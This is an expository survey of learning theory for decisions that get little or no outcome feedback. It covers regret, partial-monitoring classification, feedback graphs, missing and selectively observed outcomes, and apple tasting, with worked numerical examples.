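# Learning and exploitation when important decisions get no outcome feedback

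## What does it mean for a decision to get no outcome feedback?

A decision gets no outcome feedback when the decision-maker never finds out how well it turned out. The decision-maker, called a "learner" in the research literature, may be a person, a firm, a court or a computer program. Learners normally improve by seeing the consequences of their decisions. A cook tastes the soup and uses less salt next time, and a program that chooses advertisements counts the clicks and changes its choices. Without this feedback, a learner can make decisions for years and not improve.

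Several literatures are relevant to this problem, and they developed somewhat separately. Bandit theory studies learners who see only the results of the options they tried. Partial monitoring generalizes this to learners who may not see even those results. Statisticians have also long studied missing data. All of these literatures can start from the same description of a single decision.

### One round of a repeated decision

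In each round, the learner faces a situation, such as a loan application, and takes an action. The action and facts about the world that the learner does not know determine a reward, which is what the decision is worth to the learner. (A loss is a reward with the sign reversed.) The learner then observes a signal. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, write reward and signal as two separate functions of the situation, the action and the unknown facts, so the signal need not reveal the reward.

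In the simplest version of partial monitoring, two tables describe the whole problem. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, use one table for losses and one for signals, each with a row for every action and a column for every state of the world. The learner knows both tables but not which column applies. When it chooses an action, it incurs the loss in that row and the true column, but sees only the signal in the same position in the other table. If two columns have the same signal in that row, the learner cannot tell them apart by taking that action.

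The kinds of feedback differ only in what the signal table contains. With full feedback, the learner sees what every action would have earned. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an investor who puts all his wealth into one stock each day and can see the closing prices of all the others. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. For example, a website that shows a visitor one advertisement learns whether he clicked on it, but not whether he would have clicked on any of the others. With no feedback, the signal is the same whatever happens. In a small game from *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), the learner guesses which of two states the world is in and incurs a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, but all four cells of the signal table hold the same symbol.

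To judge an action, a learner needs information about its reward, but that information can come from taking a different action. Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who stands each day in one of several places. Criminals who notice him go away, and in the evening he reads a report of every crime committed in the city. He never knows whether he prevented anything, so he observes everything except his own reward. Yet he can learn at about the same rate as someone with full feedback, because on the days he stands elsewhere, the report shows what happens in the place he left.

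### Regret

The usual measure of learning is regret, the total reward of the best fixed action minus the learner's own total over T rounds:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Here r<sub>t</sub>(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and a<sub>t</sub> is the action the learner took. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round falls towards zero. For example, a regret of √T is 10 after 100 rounds (0.1 per round) and 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round). If regret is linear, the learner keeps losing the same amount per round. Theorists sort finite partial-monitoring games into four classes by how fast regret grows, and they call games in the worst class, where growth is linear, "hopeless".

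Regret depends on the rewards of actions that the learner did not take, so in general nobody can calculate it from the record of what happened. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, gives this as one reason not to use regret to compare a decision-maker with a rival adviser. A program's regret guarantee is a theorem about its method under stated assumptions, not a measurement of how the program performed.

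### Kinds of missing outcome

Standard models assume that the decision-maker gets a signal of the chosen action's reward every time, before the next decision. They also assume that errors in these signals average out and that no single reward is large enough to outweigh the rest. People use "poor feedback" loosely to mean that any of these assumptions fails, but some failures do much more harm than others.

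Noise is the mildest, and strictly speaking it breaks no assumption at all. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, build it into their model as an error with mean zero and without heavy tails. The average of many such observations settles on the truth. (An error with a mean other than zero is another matter, since no amount of averaging removes it.)

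A learner can fully observe a rare outcome when it happens, but it may not happen soon enough to inform the learner's decisions. Suppose an action earns 1 per round but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of losing 100,000. It loses about 9 per round on average, yet roughly nine in ten learners who take it 1,000 times will never see the large loss and will conclude that the action is good. The assumption that fails here is that rewards are bounded. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that most work on sequential decisions assumes errors are recoverable, and it drops the assumption of recoverability by allowing a single action to cause an arbitrarily large loss.

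Delay breaks the assumption that the signal arrives before the next decision. Joulani and colleagues found that its effect on regret depends on where the outcomes come from. If they are independent draws from a fixed distribution, delay adds a term that depends on the largest number of signals outstanding at once. If an adversary may choose them, delay multiplies the regret bound. When the delay is a constant τ rounds, the learner can run τ + 1 copies of the learning program in rotation, so that each copy receives its signal before its next turn. If a method's regret over T rounds is at most f(T) without delay, the regret with rotation is at most (τ + 1) · f(T/(τ + 1)). For a method with regret of order √T, a delay of 99 rounds makes this bound ten times as large, and regret per round still goes to zero as T grows. But if the delay is as long as the whole run, the bound becomes linear in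 T, because no signal arrives in time to inform a decision.

Some outcomes are lost before the learner sees them. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) separates losses that are unrelated to the result, such as when a power cut wipes part of the data, from losses that depend on it. In the first case, the learner can ignore the missing outcomes, but the regret bound grows by a factor of 1/√γ, where γ is the share of outcomes that survive. Losing three quarters of the outcomes therefore doubles the bound.

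In the other case, where only some outcomes are recorded, the record can mislead the learner. For example, drug C might cure 40 patients in 100, while half of the 60 who are not cured stop reporting. The record would then show 40 cures among 70 patients, or 57 per cent. If drug D cures 50 in 100 and nobody drops out, a learner that trusts the record will wrongly prefer C, and more data will strengthen that preference. These numbers are invented, but Mahrooghi and colleagues' leading example has the same pattern, with patients who have severe side effects dropping out of cancer trials. The learner goes wrong by assuming that the recorded outcomes are a fair sample. It can correct for this if some measurement taken on every patient, such as the severity of side effects, accounts for who drops out. It averages the recorded outcomes within each level of severity, then weights each average by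 the share of all patients at that level. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that any policy without access to such a measurement has linear regret in some problems of this kind. All their methods also require every action to have some positive chance of its outcome being seen.

Then there are outcomes that appear only after certain actions. The standard example is a lender who sees repayment only on the loans it approves. Statisticians call the resulting records selective labels, and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds the same structure in bail hearings and in hiring. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, set up the lender's decision with the simplest possible payoffs:

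| Action | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | reward +1; lender sees repayment | reward −1; lender sees default |
| Reject | reward 0; lender sees nothing | reward 0; lender sees nothing |

Real loans are less symmetrical. The simulated lender in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) earns the interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole principal on a default. At 25 per cent interest, it breaks even when four in five borrowers repay. Wei represents this asymmetry with a number c between 0 and 1. A repaid loan is worth 1 − c, a default loses c, and a rejection is worth 0, so the lender should approve an applicant whenever the chance of repayment exceeds c. In the example above, c is 0.8.

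Whether missing feedback on rejected applicants breaks the bandit model depends on how the lender values a rejection. If a rejection is worth exactly zero, Pacchiano and colleagues can treat the problem as a bandit with two actions, one of which has a known reward. Even then, the lender's data violate the assumption behind ordinary statistical prediction that the cases one learns from resemble the cases one has to decide. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) criticizes lenders for often building new scoring rules from truncated records. If rejecting an applicant who would have repaid also counts as a cost, the lender can't observe the reward of the action it chose, and Wei calls that cost unknowable. The lender can still learn about doubtful applicants by approving some of them and seeing whether they repay.

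In the last case, nothing the learner does can reveal the outcome. The chance of seeing it is zero, whereas Mahrooghi and colleagues require a positive chance. The mathematics here is different in kind from that of delayed or lost outcomes, even though this case looks like an extreme form of them.

### The two-world argument

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions for 1,000 rounds. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 per round. Action B gives 0.8 per round in one possible world and 0.2 in the other. Nothing the learner can do, including taking B, gives any evidence about which world it is in.

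The learner's choices can depend only on its observations and any coin tosses it makes. Both are alike in the two worlds, so the number of rounds in which it takes B, averaged over its coin tosses, is the same in each. Call this number m. In the world where B yields 0.8, the learner loses 0.3 in every round it spends on A, for a total regret of 0.3 × (1,000 − m). In the world where B yields 0.2, it loses 0.3 in every round it spends on B, for a total of 0.3 × m. The two regrets add up to 300, so at least one of them is 150 or more. A learner that always plays A loses 300 in the first world and nothing in the second, while one that splits its rounds evenly loses 150 in each. No learner can keep its regret below 150 in both worlds, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds, at 0.15 per round.

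Alon and colleagues prove a general form of this. Suppose there is an action whose loss is not revealed by any action, including itself. If that loss is either 0 on every round or 1 on every round, and every other action has a loss of ½, then any learner has an expected regret of at least T/4 over T rounds in at least one of these two cases.

More data does not help, because the extra rounds look the same in both worlds. More computing does not help either, because a program can only transform the record it has, and that record is the same in both worlds. Statisticians say that B's reward is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would not determine it. The problem becomes much easier if the learner can see B's rewards. Suppose B's reward is 1 with probability 0.8 in one world and 0.2 in the other, and 0 otherwise. Ten tries in the better world would typically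 bring eight successes and two failures, which shifts the odds between the worlds by a factor of about 4,000. In the worse world, the ten tries lose 3 units of reward on average, compared with a minimum loss of 150 for the learner who cannot see B's rewards.

The argument holds only if the learner cannot rule out either world in advance. Kirschner and colleagues give a game in which every signal is identical and the learner still has zero regret, because it knows beforehand that the first action is better in every possible state. When they widen the set of states so that the second action might be better, every learner has linear regret in at least one case. Prior knowledge can therefore identify the better action when data cannot, but knowing only that one world is more likely still leaves a risk of choosing wrongly. A learner that gives the favourable world a probability of 70 per cent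 should take B, which is worth 0.62 to it on average. After 1,000 rounds its probability is still 70 per cent, and if the other world is the real one, it has lost 300 without knowing it.

### Why high stakes make it worse

The floor on the loss in the two-world argument is half the gap in reward between the two actions, times the number of rounds. The damage therefore scales with the stakes, meaning the difference in reward between the best and worst actions in a decision. Suppose a learner sees the outcomes of 990 decisions with stakes of at most 1 each, but never sees the outcomes of ten others with stakes of 1,000 each. It may learn to make the 990 perfectly and still have no evidence on about nine tenths of the total stakes.

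There are reasons to expect important decisions to lack outcome feedback fairly often, though not always, since a surgeon's most serious errors can show within hours. Small decisions tend to come up repeatedly, so a bandit learner can try next week what it passed over this week. Large ones are frequently made once, in circumstances that never recur, so nobody sees what the alternative would have led to. Babichenko's examples are geopolitical choices, corporate strategies and major life decisions. He shows that if a government and its opposition each simply recommend what they think best, even an outside judge cannot tell from what follows whether the opposition's course would have turned out better. Trying the other option to find out is also a poor remedy when a single mistake may be irreparable.

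Many everyday decisions get no outcome feedback. Someone who turns down a job abroad never learns how that life would have gone. A patient who has a preventive operation and stays well cannot know whether she would have fallen ill without it. A donor to a distant charity will probably get a thank-you letter, but may never find out whether the money helped anyone.

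## Which kinds of feedback make learning possible?

Most real feedback falls between the two-world argument, where no action gives any evidence and learning fails, and full feedback, where learning succeeds. The theory of partial monitoring identifies which signals are sufficient for learning, at least in problems with finitely many actions and states of the world. It also shows how much slower learning becomes when getting useful signals requires taking worse actions.

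### A spam filter that can ask

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* illustrates most of the theory with a small spam-filter game. The filter can file an email as spam, deliver it, or ask the user what it is. Misclassifying an email incurs a loss of 1, and asking incurs a loss of c.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | What the filter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 0 | 1 | nothing |
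| Deliver | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| Ask the user | c | c | the true label |

Suppose a share p of the emails is spam. The average loss per email is then 1 − p for filing everything as spam, p for delivering everything, and c for asking every time. If c is 0.25, the best fixed action is delivering when p is below 0.25, asking when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and filing when p is above 0.75. Theorists call the set of distributions for which an action is best that action's cell. Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border, so asking is a neighbour of both filing and delivering, which are not neighbours of each other.

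If c is 0.6, asking is never the best fixed action. The cells of the two verdicts now meet at p = 0.5, which makes the verdicts neighbours. (With three states of the world, the possible distributions fill a triangle and the cells are polygons inside it. Neighbours must then share a whole side, since touching at a corner is not enough.)

Learning is difficult at the borders between cells. A learner with a rough idea of p can usually rule out most actions, and then only has to choose between neighbouring ones.

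### What the signals have to reveal

The learner only needs to know the differences between the actions' losses, not the losses themselves. Someone who can tell how much better one wine is than another can pick the best bottle without scoring any of them.

A pair of actions a and b is globally observable if the learner can work out the difference between their losses from the signals of all the actions together. In symbols, there must be a scoring rule v that gives a number to each combination of action and signal, such that for every state i

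$$\ell_a(i)-\ell_b(i)=\sum_{k} v\big(k,\Phi_k(i)\big)$$

Here ℓ<sub>a</sub>(i) is the loss of action a in state i, and Φ<sub>k</sub>(i) is the signal that action k gives in that state. In the spam game, filing loses 1 less than delivering if the email is spam and 1 more if it is legitimate. The rule therefore assigns −1 to the answer "spam", +1 to the answer "legitimate" and 0 to everything else. A game is globally observable if such a rule exists for every pair of neighbours.

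The learner takes only one action per round, so it never observes all the terms of this sum at once. To estimate the sum, it chooses actions at random and divides each score by the probability of the action that produced it. For example, a filter that requests feedback on one email in ten counts each answer ten times. The estimate is correct on average, but it gets noisier as the filter requests feedback less often.

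Local observability is a stricter condition, under which the scoring rule for two neighbours may use only the signals of those two actions, or of any action whose losses are a weighted average of theirs. With c at 0.25, the spam game meets this condition. Asking loses 0.75 less than delivering if the email is spam and 0.25 more if it is legitimate, and the answers to the filter's own questions are enough to estimate this difference. With c at 0.6, the game does not meet the condition, because the neighbours are now the two verdicts and neither gives any signal. The filter can still learn which verdict is better, but only by asking, which is never the best fixed action at this value of c, whatever emails arrive.

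### The classification theorem

Minimax regret is the regret of the best possible learner in the case that is worst for it. The classification theorem says that for every finite game this quantity grows in one of four ways. The spam game can fall into any of the four classes, depending on the price and quality of the answers:

| Spam game | Condition | Class | Minimax regret | Scale at T = 1,000,000 |
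|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking is free | one action is best in every state | trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Asking costs at most 0.5 | locally observable | easy | √T | 1,000 |
| Asking costs more than 0.5 | globally but not locally observable | hard | T<sup>2/3</sup> | 10,000 |
| Asking costs something and reveals nothing | not globally observable | hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

The rates leave out constants and, in some easy games, logarithmic factors. The game is still easy when the loss from asking is exactly 0.5, because that loss is then the average of the losses from the two verdicts.

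For games with two states, Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give a test that is easy to do by hand. In such games every action either reveals the state or reveals nothing. List the actions that are best for some value of p, in order of p. If at least one action on the list reveals the state and no two actions next to each other are both silent, the game is easy. At a price of 0.25 the list is deliver, ask, file, so the silent actions are separated. At 0.6 it is deliver, file. (The test excludes certain borderline games, such as the one with a price of exactly 0.5.)

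Trivial games need no learning. The two-world argument applies to hopeless games. If no scoring rule gives the difference between two neighbouring actions, there are two distributions of states, one on each side of their border, that produce the same signals at the same rates whatever the learner does.

In easy games, the square root comes from a balance between the size of a mistake and the time it takes to detect it. Suppose two neighbours differ by an amount g in average loss. The learner needs about 1/g² observations to tell which is better, and it loses at most g per round until then, or about 1/g in total. It also cannot lose more than gT over T rounds. The first limit falls as g grows and the second rises, so the worst gap is where they are equal, at g = 1/√T, and the loss there is about √T. Over a million rounds, that gap is 0.001.

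### The price of a revealing action

In hard games, the learner has to get information by taking an action that would otherwise never be worth taking. The simplest case is a test that incurs a loss of 1 and reveals everything, while all other actions reveal nothing. Antos and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that incurs the same loss for asking a question as for making a mistake.

Suppose the learner tests in m rounds and then sticks with whichever action looks better. The tests cost m. The estimated difference between the two actions is off by about 1/√m, so the learner may end up with an action that is worse by about that much in every remaining round. The total is roughly

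$$m+\frac{T}{\sqrt{m}}$$

For T = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, this gives 10,000 for the tests and 10,000 for the remaining error. The total is 20,000, whereas the square root of T is only 1,000. With 1,000 tests the total rises to about 32,600, because the estimate is too rough. With 100,000 tests it rises to about 103,000, because the tests alone add 100,000. The total is lowest, at about 18,900, with about 6,300 tests. In general, the best m and the resulting total are both proportional to T<sup>2/3</sup>.

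Spreading the tests out or choosing them more cleverly does not improve the rate. Suppose one action is better than the other by about 1/√m in one world and worse by about the same amount in a second world. A learner that makes many fewer than m tests cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it loses about T/√m in at least one of them. A learner that makes m tests loses m on the tests themselves.

In easy games, unlike hard ones, a test adds less loss as the decision becomes closer. When asking carries a loss of 0.25 and a spam filter is unsure whether to ask or deliver, the two actions have nearly the same expected loss, so asking adds very little. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this in their algorithm. If a learner is about to file an email with probability 0.4, deliver it with probability 0.5 and ask with probability 0.1, it can move 0.4 from filing and 0.4 from delivering to asking. Its average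 loss then falls by 0.2 whether or not the email is spam, and it asks nine times as often.

The theorem's exponent changes as soon as the loss from asking a question passes 0.5, but the difference in total loss takes many rounds to become large. When the loss from asking is 0.51 and p is close to 0.5, a question adds only 0.01 more loss than a guess. The same calculation with tests that each add a loss of 0.01 gives a total of about 4,000 over a million rounds.

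*Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) covers all these rates with one formula. Let λ be the smallest power for which the learner can always get information of order r<sup>λ</sup> from a round with regret r. Minimax regret then grows roughly as T<sup>1−1/λ</sup>. In a bandit, one look at a gap of size r gives information of order r², so λ is 2 and the rate is √T. With a revealing action, a learner that tests with probability r gets that information in only a fraction r of the rounds. The average information per round is therefore of order r³, so λ is 3 and the rate is T<sup>2/3</sup>. Lattimore also shows that the division into four classes requires a finite number of states. With infinitely many, the exponent of T can be anything from ½ to 1.

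### How the theorem was proved

Rustichini began the work in 1999 with a weaker definition of regret. In 2001, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer took up the ordinary definition and, as Antos and colleagues recount, showed that every finite game has either linear regret or regret of at most about T<sup>3/4</sup>. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the T<sup>3/4</sup> limit to T<sup>2/3</sup> and found a game in which no learner can do better. They left open which games allow a faster rate.

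Antos and colleagues answered this question for nearly all games with two states. Foster and Rakhlin published an algorithm for locally observable games in 2012, and by 2014 Bartók and colleagues had classified every finite game except those with degenerate actions. A degenerate action is best only on a border between cells, as asking is when its loss is exactly 0.5. It is never the only best action, but it may be the one that gives the learner information.

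*Cleaning up the neighborhood* closed this gap in 2018 and corrected mistakes in the earlier proofs, two of which had swapped an average and a maximum. Its algorithm gives each action a set of weights on that action's neighbours, then combines these weights into one set of probabilities for the round. It also takes degenerate actions more often than a fixed small rate would allow, because taking them only occasionally does not give enough information to achieve the √T rate.

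The theorem describes how regret grows but gives little information about its size. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) points out that the constants in earlier bounds for easy games could be arbitrarily large, even with few actions and states. The paper proves a bound without such constants for games that have no degenerate actions, and Lattimore and Szepesvári's exploration algorithm later came close to it. For the spam game with a price of 0.25, the algorithm guarantees regret of at most about 38,000 over a million rounds. That is more than the rough figure of 20,000 for the revealing action, even though the spam game is in the easier class. The guarantee is an upper limit from a general theorem, so the actual regret may be much lower.

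The classification has been extended beyond finite tables. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) extends the same three growth rates to problems in which losses and signals are linear functions of an unknown vector. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) study learners that see a description of each case before deciding, as a spam filter reads the email. The exponents stay the same, even though the learner is now compared with the best action for each description. However, the learner must start with a set of statistical models that includes a correct one.

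In one example from Balagopalan and colleagues, a service answers questions with either a cheap language model or an expensive one. Serving the cheap answer never reveals whether it was right. Querying the expensive model costs 1 and shows whether the two agree. The game is easy because querying is sometimes the best action anyway. But the expensive model's answer counts as correct in this game, so the service could never detect a mistake that both models make.

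### Feedback graphs

A graph can replace the tables when each action either reveals another action's loss completely or reveals nothing about it. In the feedback graphs of Alon and colleagues, each action is a point, and an arrow from one action to another means that taking the first reveals the loss of the second. An arrow from an action to itself means that taking that action reveals its own loss.

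| Class of graph | Condition | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | each action's loss is visible from that action itself or from all the others | √(αT) |
| Weakly observable | each action's loss is visible from somewhere, but at least one does not meet the condition above | δ<sup>1/3</sup> T<sup>2/3</sup> |
| Unobservable | at least one action's loss is visible from nowhere | T |

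The rates again leave out logarithmic factors. Here α is the size of the largest group of actions that reveal nothing about one another, and δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the weakly observable losses. Both are properties of the graph, so the graph shows how regret depends on the number of actions as well as on T.

Full feedback and bandit feedback are both strongly observable, as is the feedback a police officer gets when he sees every crime except those he prevents. Alon and colleagues prove that an officer choosing among K locations can keep his regret to at most 5√(T ln K), which matches the full-feedback rate up to a constant factor. The revealing-action problem is weakly observable because only the revealing action shows the losses of the other actions.

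These conditions arise from the noise in the learner's estimates. The learner estimates a loss by dividing what it sees by P, the probability of seeing it. If it takes an action with probability q, noise in the estimate of that action's loss adds to regret in proportion to q(1 − q)/P. When the action reveals its own loss, P is at least about q, so this ratio is at most about 1. The same limit holds when all the other actions reveal the loss, because P is then at least about 1 − q. But if only a test reveals it, P may be as small as the share of rounds spent on tests, and the ratio can become very large. Alon and colleagues' algorithm therefore tests in about 1/T<sup>1/3</sup> of the T rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 tests, as in the calculation above.

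Losing a little feedback can make regret grow faster, because removing one or two arrows is enough to turn any strongly observable graph into a weakly observable one. Suppose a website sees the clicks on each of its advertisements and can also pay for a survey that rates them all. Its regret grows as √T. If click tracking fails for one advertisement, the survey becomes the only way to judge it, and regret grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>.

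### Missing signals that do little harm

Some gaps in feedback don't change the rate at which regret grows. Dekel, Hazan and Koren study one such gap in *The Blinded Bandit*, where the learner gets no feedback in any round in which it changes its action. One of their examples is a campaign to reduce road accidents, where the new accident rate takes time to measure. A restaurant website has a similar problem when it changes its design, because users are confused or curious at first and their behavior reveals little about the design's quality.

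Their algorithm tosses a coin for each round in advance. It may change its action in a round only if that round's toss is heads and the previous one was tails. It learns from a round only if that round's toss is tails and the next one is heads. No round can meet both conditions, so the algorithm never needs a signal it cannot see.

The learner updates on about a quarter of the rounds. Because the coin flips are independent of the losses, these rounds are a fair sample, and total regret is about four times the regret in them. A small correction accounts for changes in the learner's probabilities between rounds. Dekel and colleagues prove that with k actions and T rounds, regret is at most 6√(Tk log k), which is about four times the standard bound for the same method with ordinary bandit feedback, regardless of the number of rounds.

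If a learner pays a fixed charge each time it changes actions, instead of losing feedback, minimax regret rises to about T<sup>2/3</sup>. Keeping regret, excluding charges, down to √T can require a number of changes proportional to T, so the charges alone would grow linearly. A learner that misses a signal can repeat the action and see its loss in the next round, but it cannot recover a charge.

Outcomes that go missing purely by chance also do little harm. Mahrooghi and colleagues showed that they only multiply the regret bound by a constant. But even a few missing outcomes can do harm if the chance of an outcome going missing depends on what it was. They simulated ten actions whose outcomes were visible 80 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the action and on an extra measurement related to the reward. Over 100,000 rounds, the regret of a standard bandit method that ignored the measurement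 grew almost linearly, while a method that corrected for it had much lower regret.

This correction works if the measurement fully explains which outcomes are missing. Sometimes whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, as when people with very high or very low incomes decline to report them. Learning is still possible if another measurement is related to the outcome but affects reporting only through the outcome.

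Take drug C from the earlier example, on which 70 of 100 patients reported back, and suppose the clinic also recorded for all 100 whether they had a fever in the first week:

| | Reported cured | Reported not cured | Did not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| No fever | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Let x be the number of silent cured patients for each patient who reports a cure, and y the number of silent uncured patients for each one who reports no cure. The two rows then give 10x + 20y = 20 and 30x + 10y = 10, so x is 0 and y is 1. This means that every cured patient reported and half of the uncured patients did, so the clinic can calculate the true cure rate, 40 per cent, from its own records. Mahrooghi and colleagues' method solves equations of this kind.

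If fever were unrelated to cure, the two equations would carry the same information and have no unique solution. The method also fails if fever itself makes patients less likely to report, and the clinic could not detect that from these records.

### A weaker benchmark for hopeless games

In hopeless games, no learner can meet the usual benchmark of the best fixed action. Rustichini proposed comparing the learner with the best result that anyone could guarantee knowing only how often each action produces each signal. Many distributions of states may fit these frequencies, so each mixture of actions is judged by its worst result across all of them. The benchmark is the mixture whose worst result is best, which is a minimax-optimal policy given the signal frequencies. Regret compares the learner's worst-case performance with that of this mixture.

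Lattimore illustrates this with "matching pennies in the dark", the earlier game of guessing between two states without any feedback. Every distribution over the two states fits the signals, so a learner that always makes the same guess may be wrong every time. Tossing a coin guarantees an average loss of ½, which equals the benchmark, so the learner can match the benchmark from the first round without learning anything.

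When signals are partly informative, meeting the benchmark requires learning. Suppose action A always earns 0.5, while action B earns 1 in the first state, 0.6 in the second and 0 in the third. The signals show whether the first state occurred but do not distinguish the other two. If the first state occurs 70 per cent of the time, B earns between 0.70 and 0.88 on average, and the learner should take it. If the first state occurs 30 per cent of the time, B earns between 0.30 and 0.72, and the benchmark action is A. The learner is then sure of 0.5 but may be giving up as much as 0.22 per round without ever finding out.

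According to *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, Rustichini proved that in every such game some learner's regret per round against this benchmark falls to zero, but his result gave no rate. Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz later proved a general bound of T<sup>4/5</sup> on total regret. Kwon and Perchet lowered it to T<sup>2/3</sup>, which is the best possible in general. Lattimore found finite games where the rate is T<sup>4/7</sup>, which never occurs for finite games under ordinary regret.

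A learner that meets the benchmark makes full use of its signals and is protected against the worst case they allow, but it may still choose the worse action forever. In the two-world example, always taking the safe action A meets the benchmark exactly, even in the world where B would have earned 0.3 more per round. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how far the signals narrow the range of possible worlds. The same is true for agents that act over many steps and can never see some of their rewards.

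## What happens when outcomes appear only after a yes?

A lender gets one-sided feedback because it sees outcomes only after a yes. The classification theorem puts such problems in the easy class, with regret of order √T, because approving an applicant shows what both decisions would have earned and is sometimes the best decision. But a learner reaches that rate only if it keeps approving a few applicants it expects to lose money on. A learner that always takes the action that looks best can stop seeing outcomes, which leaves it unable to correct its mistakes.

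### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long gave the problem its usual name in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) and returned to it in *Apple Tasting* (2000). A learner either tastes or discards each apple in a series. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it tastes it. It sees each apple's type before deciding, and it starts with a set of candidate rules about which types are good. In the realizable case, one of these rules is right about every apple.

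Suppose there are infinitely many types of apple and exactly one is good. With full feedback, the learner can discard every apple until it learns that one it discarded was good, so it makes one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it never learns whether a discarded apple was good, so it has to taste some apples that it expects to be rotten. If it tastes one in 100 of 10,000 apples, it tastes about 100 rotten ones and discards an average of 100 good ones before it first tastes the good type, for a total of about 200 mistakes.

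Helmbold and colleagues proved a general version. Take a method that, with full feedback, wrongly accepts at most M<sub>+</sub> cases and wrongly rejects at most M<sub>−</sub>. If the learner also accepts each case that the method would reject with a small probability p, it adds at most pT wrong acceptances. Each wrong rejection now repeats about 1/p times before the learner notices it. The best choice of p gives an expected total of at most

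$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

In the example, M<sub>+</sub> is 0 and M<sub>−</sub> is 1, so the bound is 200.

No learner can do much better. An opponent can present 100 types of apple in turn, with a run of 100 apples of each type. If the learner is more likely than not to taste at least one apple in each run, all the types can be rotten, and it makes at least 50 mistakes on average. If it will probably taste nothing in some run, that type can be the only good one, and the learner has at least an even chance of missing all 100 good apples.

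In the reverse example, every type is good except one. The learner tastes everything until it meets the rotten type, and tasting that type is its only mistake. The two examples are equally easy with full feedback. They differ under one-sided feedback because the unavoidable mistake in the original example is a wrong rejection, which the learner cannot see.

In a later paper, also called *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem that expresses this difference through two properties of the set of rules. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on a deterministic learner with full feedback, and it is 1 in both examples. The effective width, W, is one more than the smallest number of wrong rejections that a learner with full feedback must allow itself in order to keep its wrong acceptances below some fixed number. With one good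 type, the learner must allow itself one wrong rejection, because otherwise it would have to taste every new type, so W is 2. With one rotten type, it doesn't need to allow any, so W is 1.

Raman and colleagues define both quantities with trees. Each point in a tree is a case, with one branch for "bad" and one for "good", and each path from top to bottom must fit at least one candidate rule. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. The effective width, W, uses trees in which each path stops once it contains w "good" branches. W is the smallest w for which these trees cannot be arbitrarily deep.

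| Effective width | Expected mistakes over T cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most a constant | all types are good except one |
| 2 or more, but finite | √T | infinitely many types, one of them good |
| infinite | T | applicants above an unknown cutoff on a continuous scale are good |

With full feedback, mistakes in the realizable case are either bounded or linear, so there is no middle row. But the constant in the top row can be very large. Any finite set of rules has an effective width of 1, even when the rules cover a million apple types and only one type is good. In that case, a learner that tastes every type once may make nearly a million mistakes, so over 10,000 apples it does better to taste one apple in 100.

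Often no rule is right about every apple. Helmbold and colleagues left this case open, and Raman and colleagues settled it up to a logarithmic factor. If L is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of apples, the lowest achievable regret against the best rule lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T). Raman and colleagues' algorithm takes a weighted vote of experts but tastes every apple with at least a minimum probability. With 100 experts and 10,000 apples, that minimum is about 1.5 per cent and regret is at most about 640.

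These methods all rely on chance. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a method that doesn't. Each time an expert recommends tasting and the learner discards the apple, that expert's weight grows exponentially. The learner tastes once the experts who recommend it have enough combined weight, and drops those experts if the apple is rotten. When some expert is always right, avoiding randomness multiplies the number of mistakes by at most about √(log T), where T is the number of apples. The difference is much larger when even the best expert makes mistakes. If the best expert makes 1,000 mistakes in a million cases, a deterministic learner may make about 32,000, while a randomized one makes a few thousand, ignoring constants. The deterministic learner does worse because an opponent can work out in advance which apples it will discard and make those the good ones.

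In all these results, someone other than the learner decides the order of the cases. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner see all n cases at the start and choose which to judge next, like a company that has read its applications and is deciding whom to interview. In the realizable case, the number of mistakes then either stays bounded, grows no faster than log n, grows at about √n, or grows linearly.

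A learner that can choose the order of its cases sometimes makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose applicants repay exactly when their credit score is above an unknown cutoff. An opponent who controls the order can always send someone whose score lies between the highest known defaulter and the lowest known repayer, which makes any learner wrong about half the time. A lender that chooses the order can start with the highest score and stop lending at the first default, after one mistake. But if there are 100 apples of each of 100 types, and at most one type is good, the order makes little difference because the learner must either taste nearly every type or risk throwing away 100 good apples.

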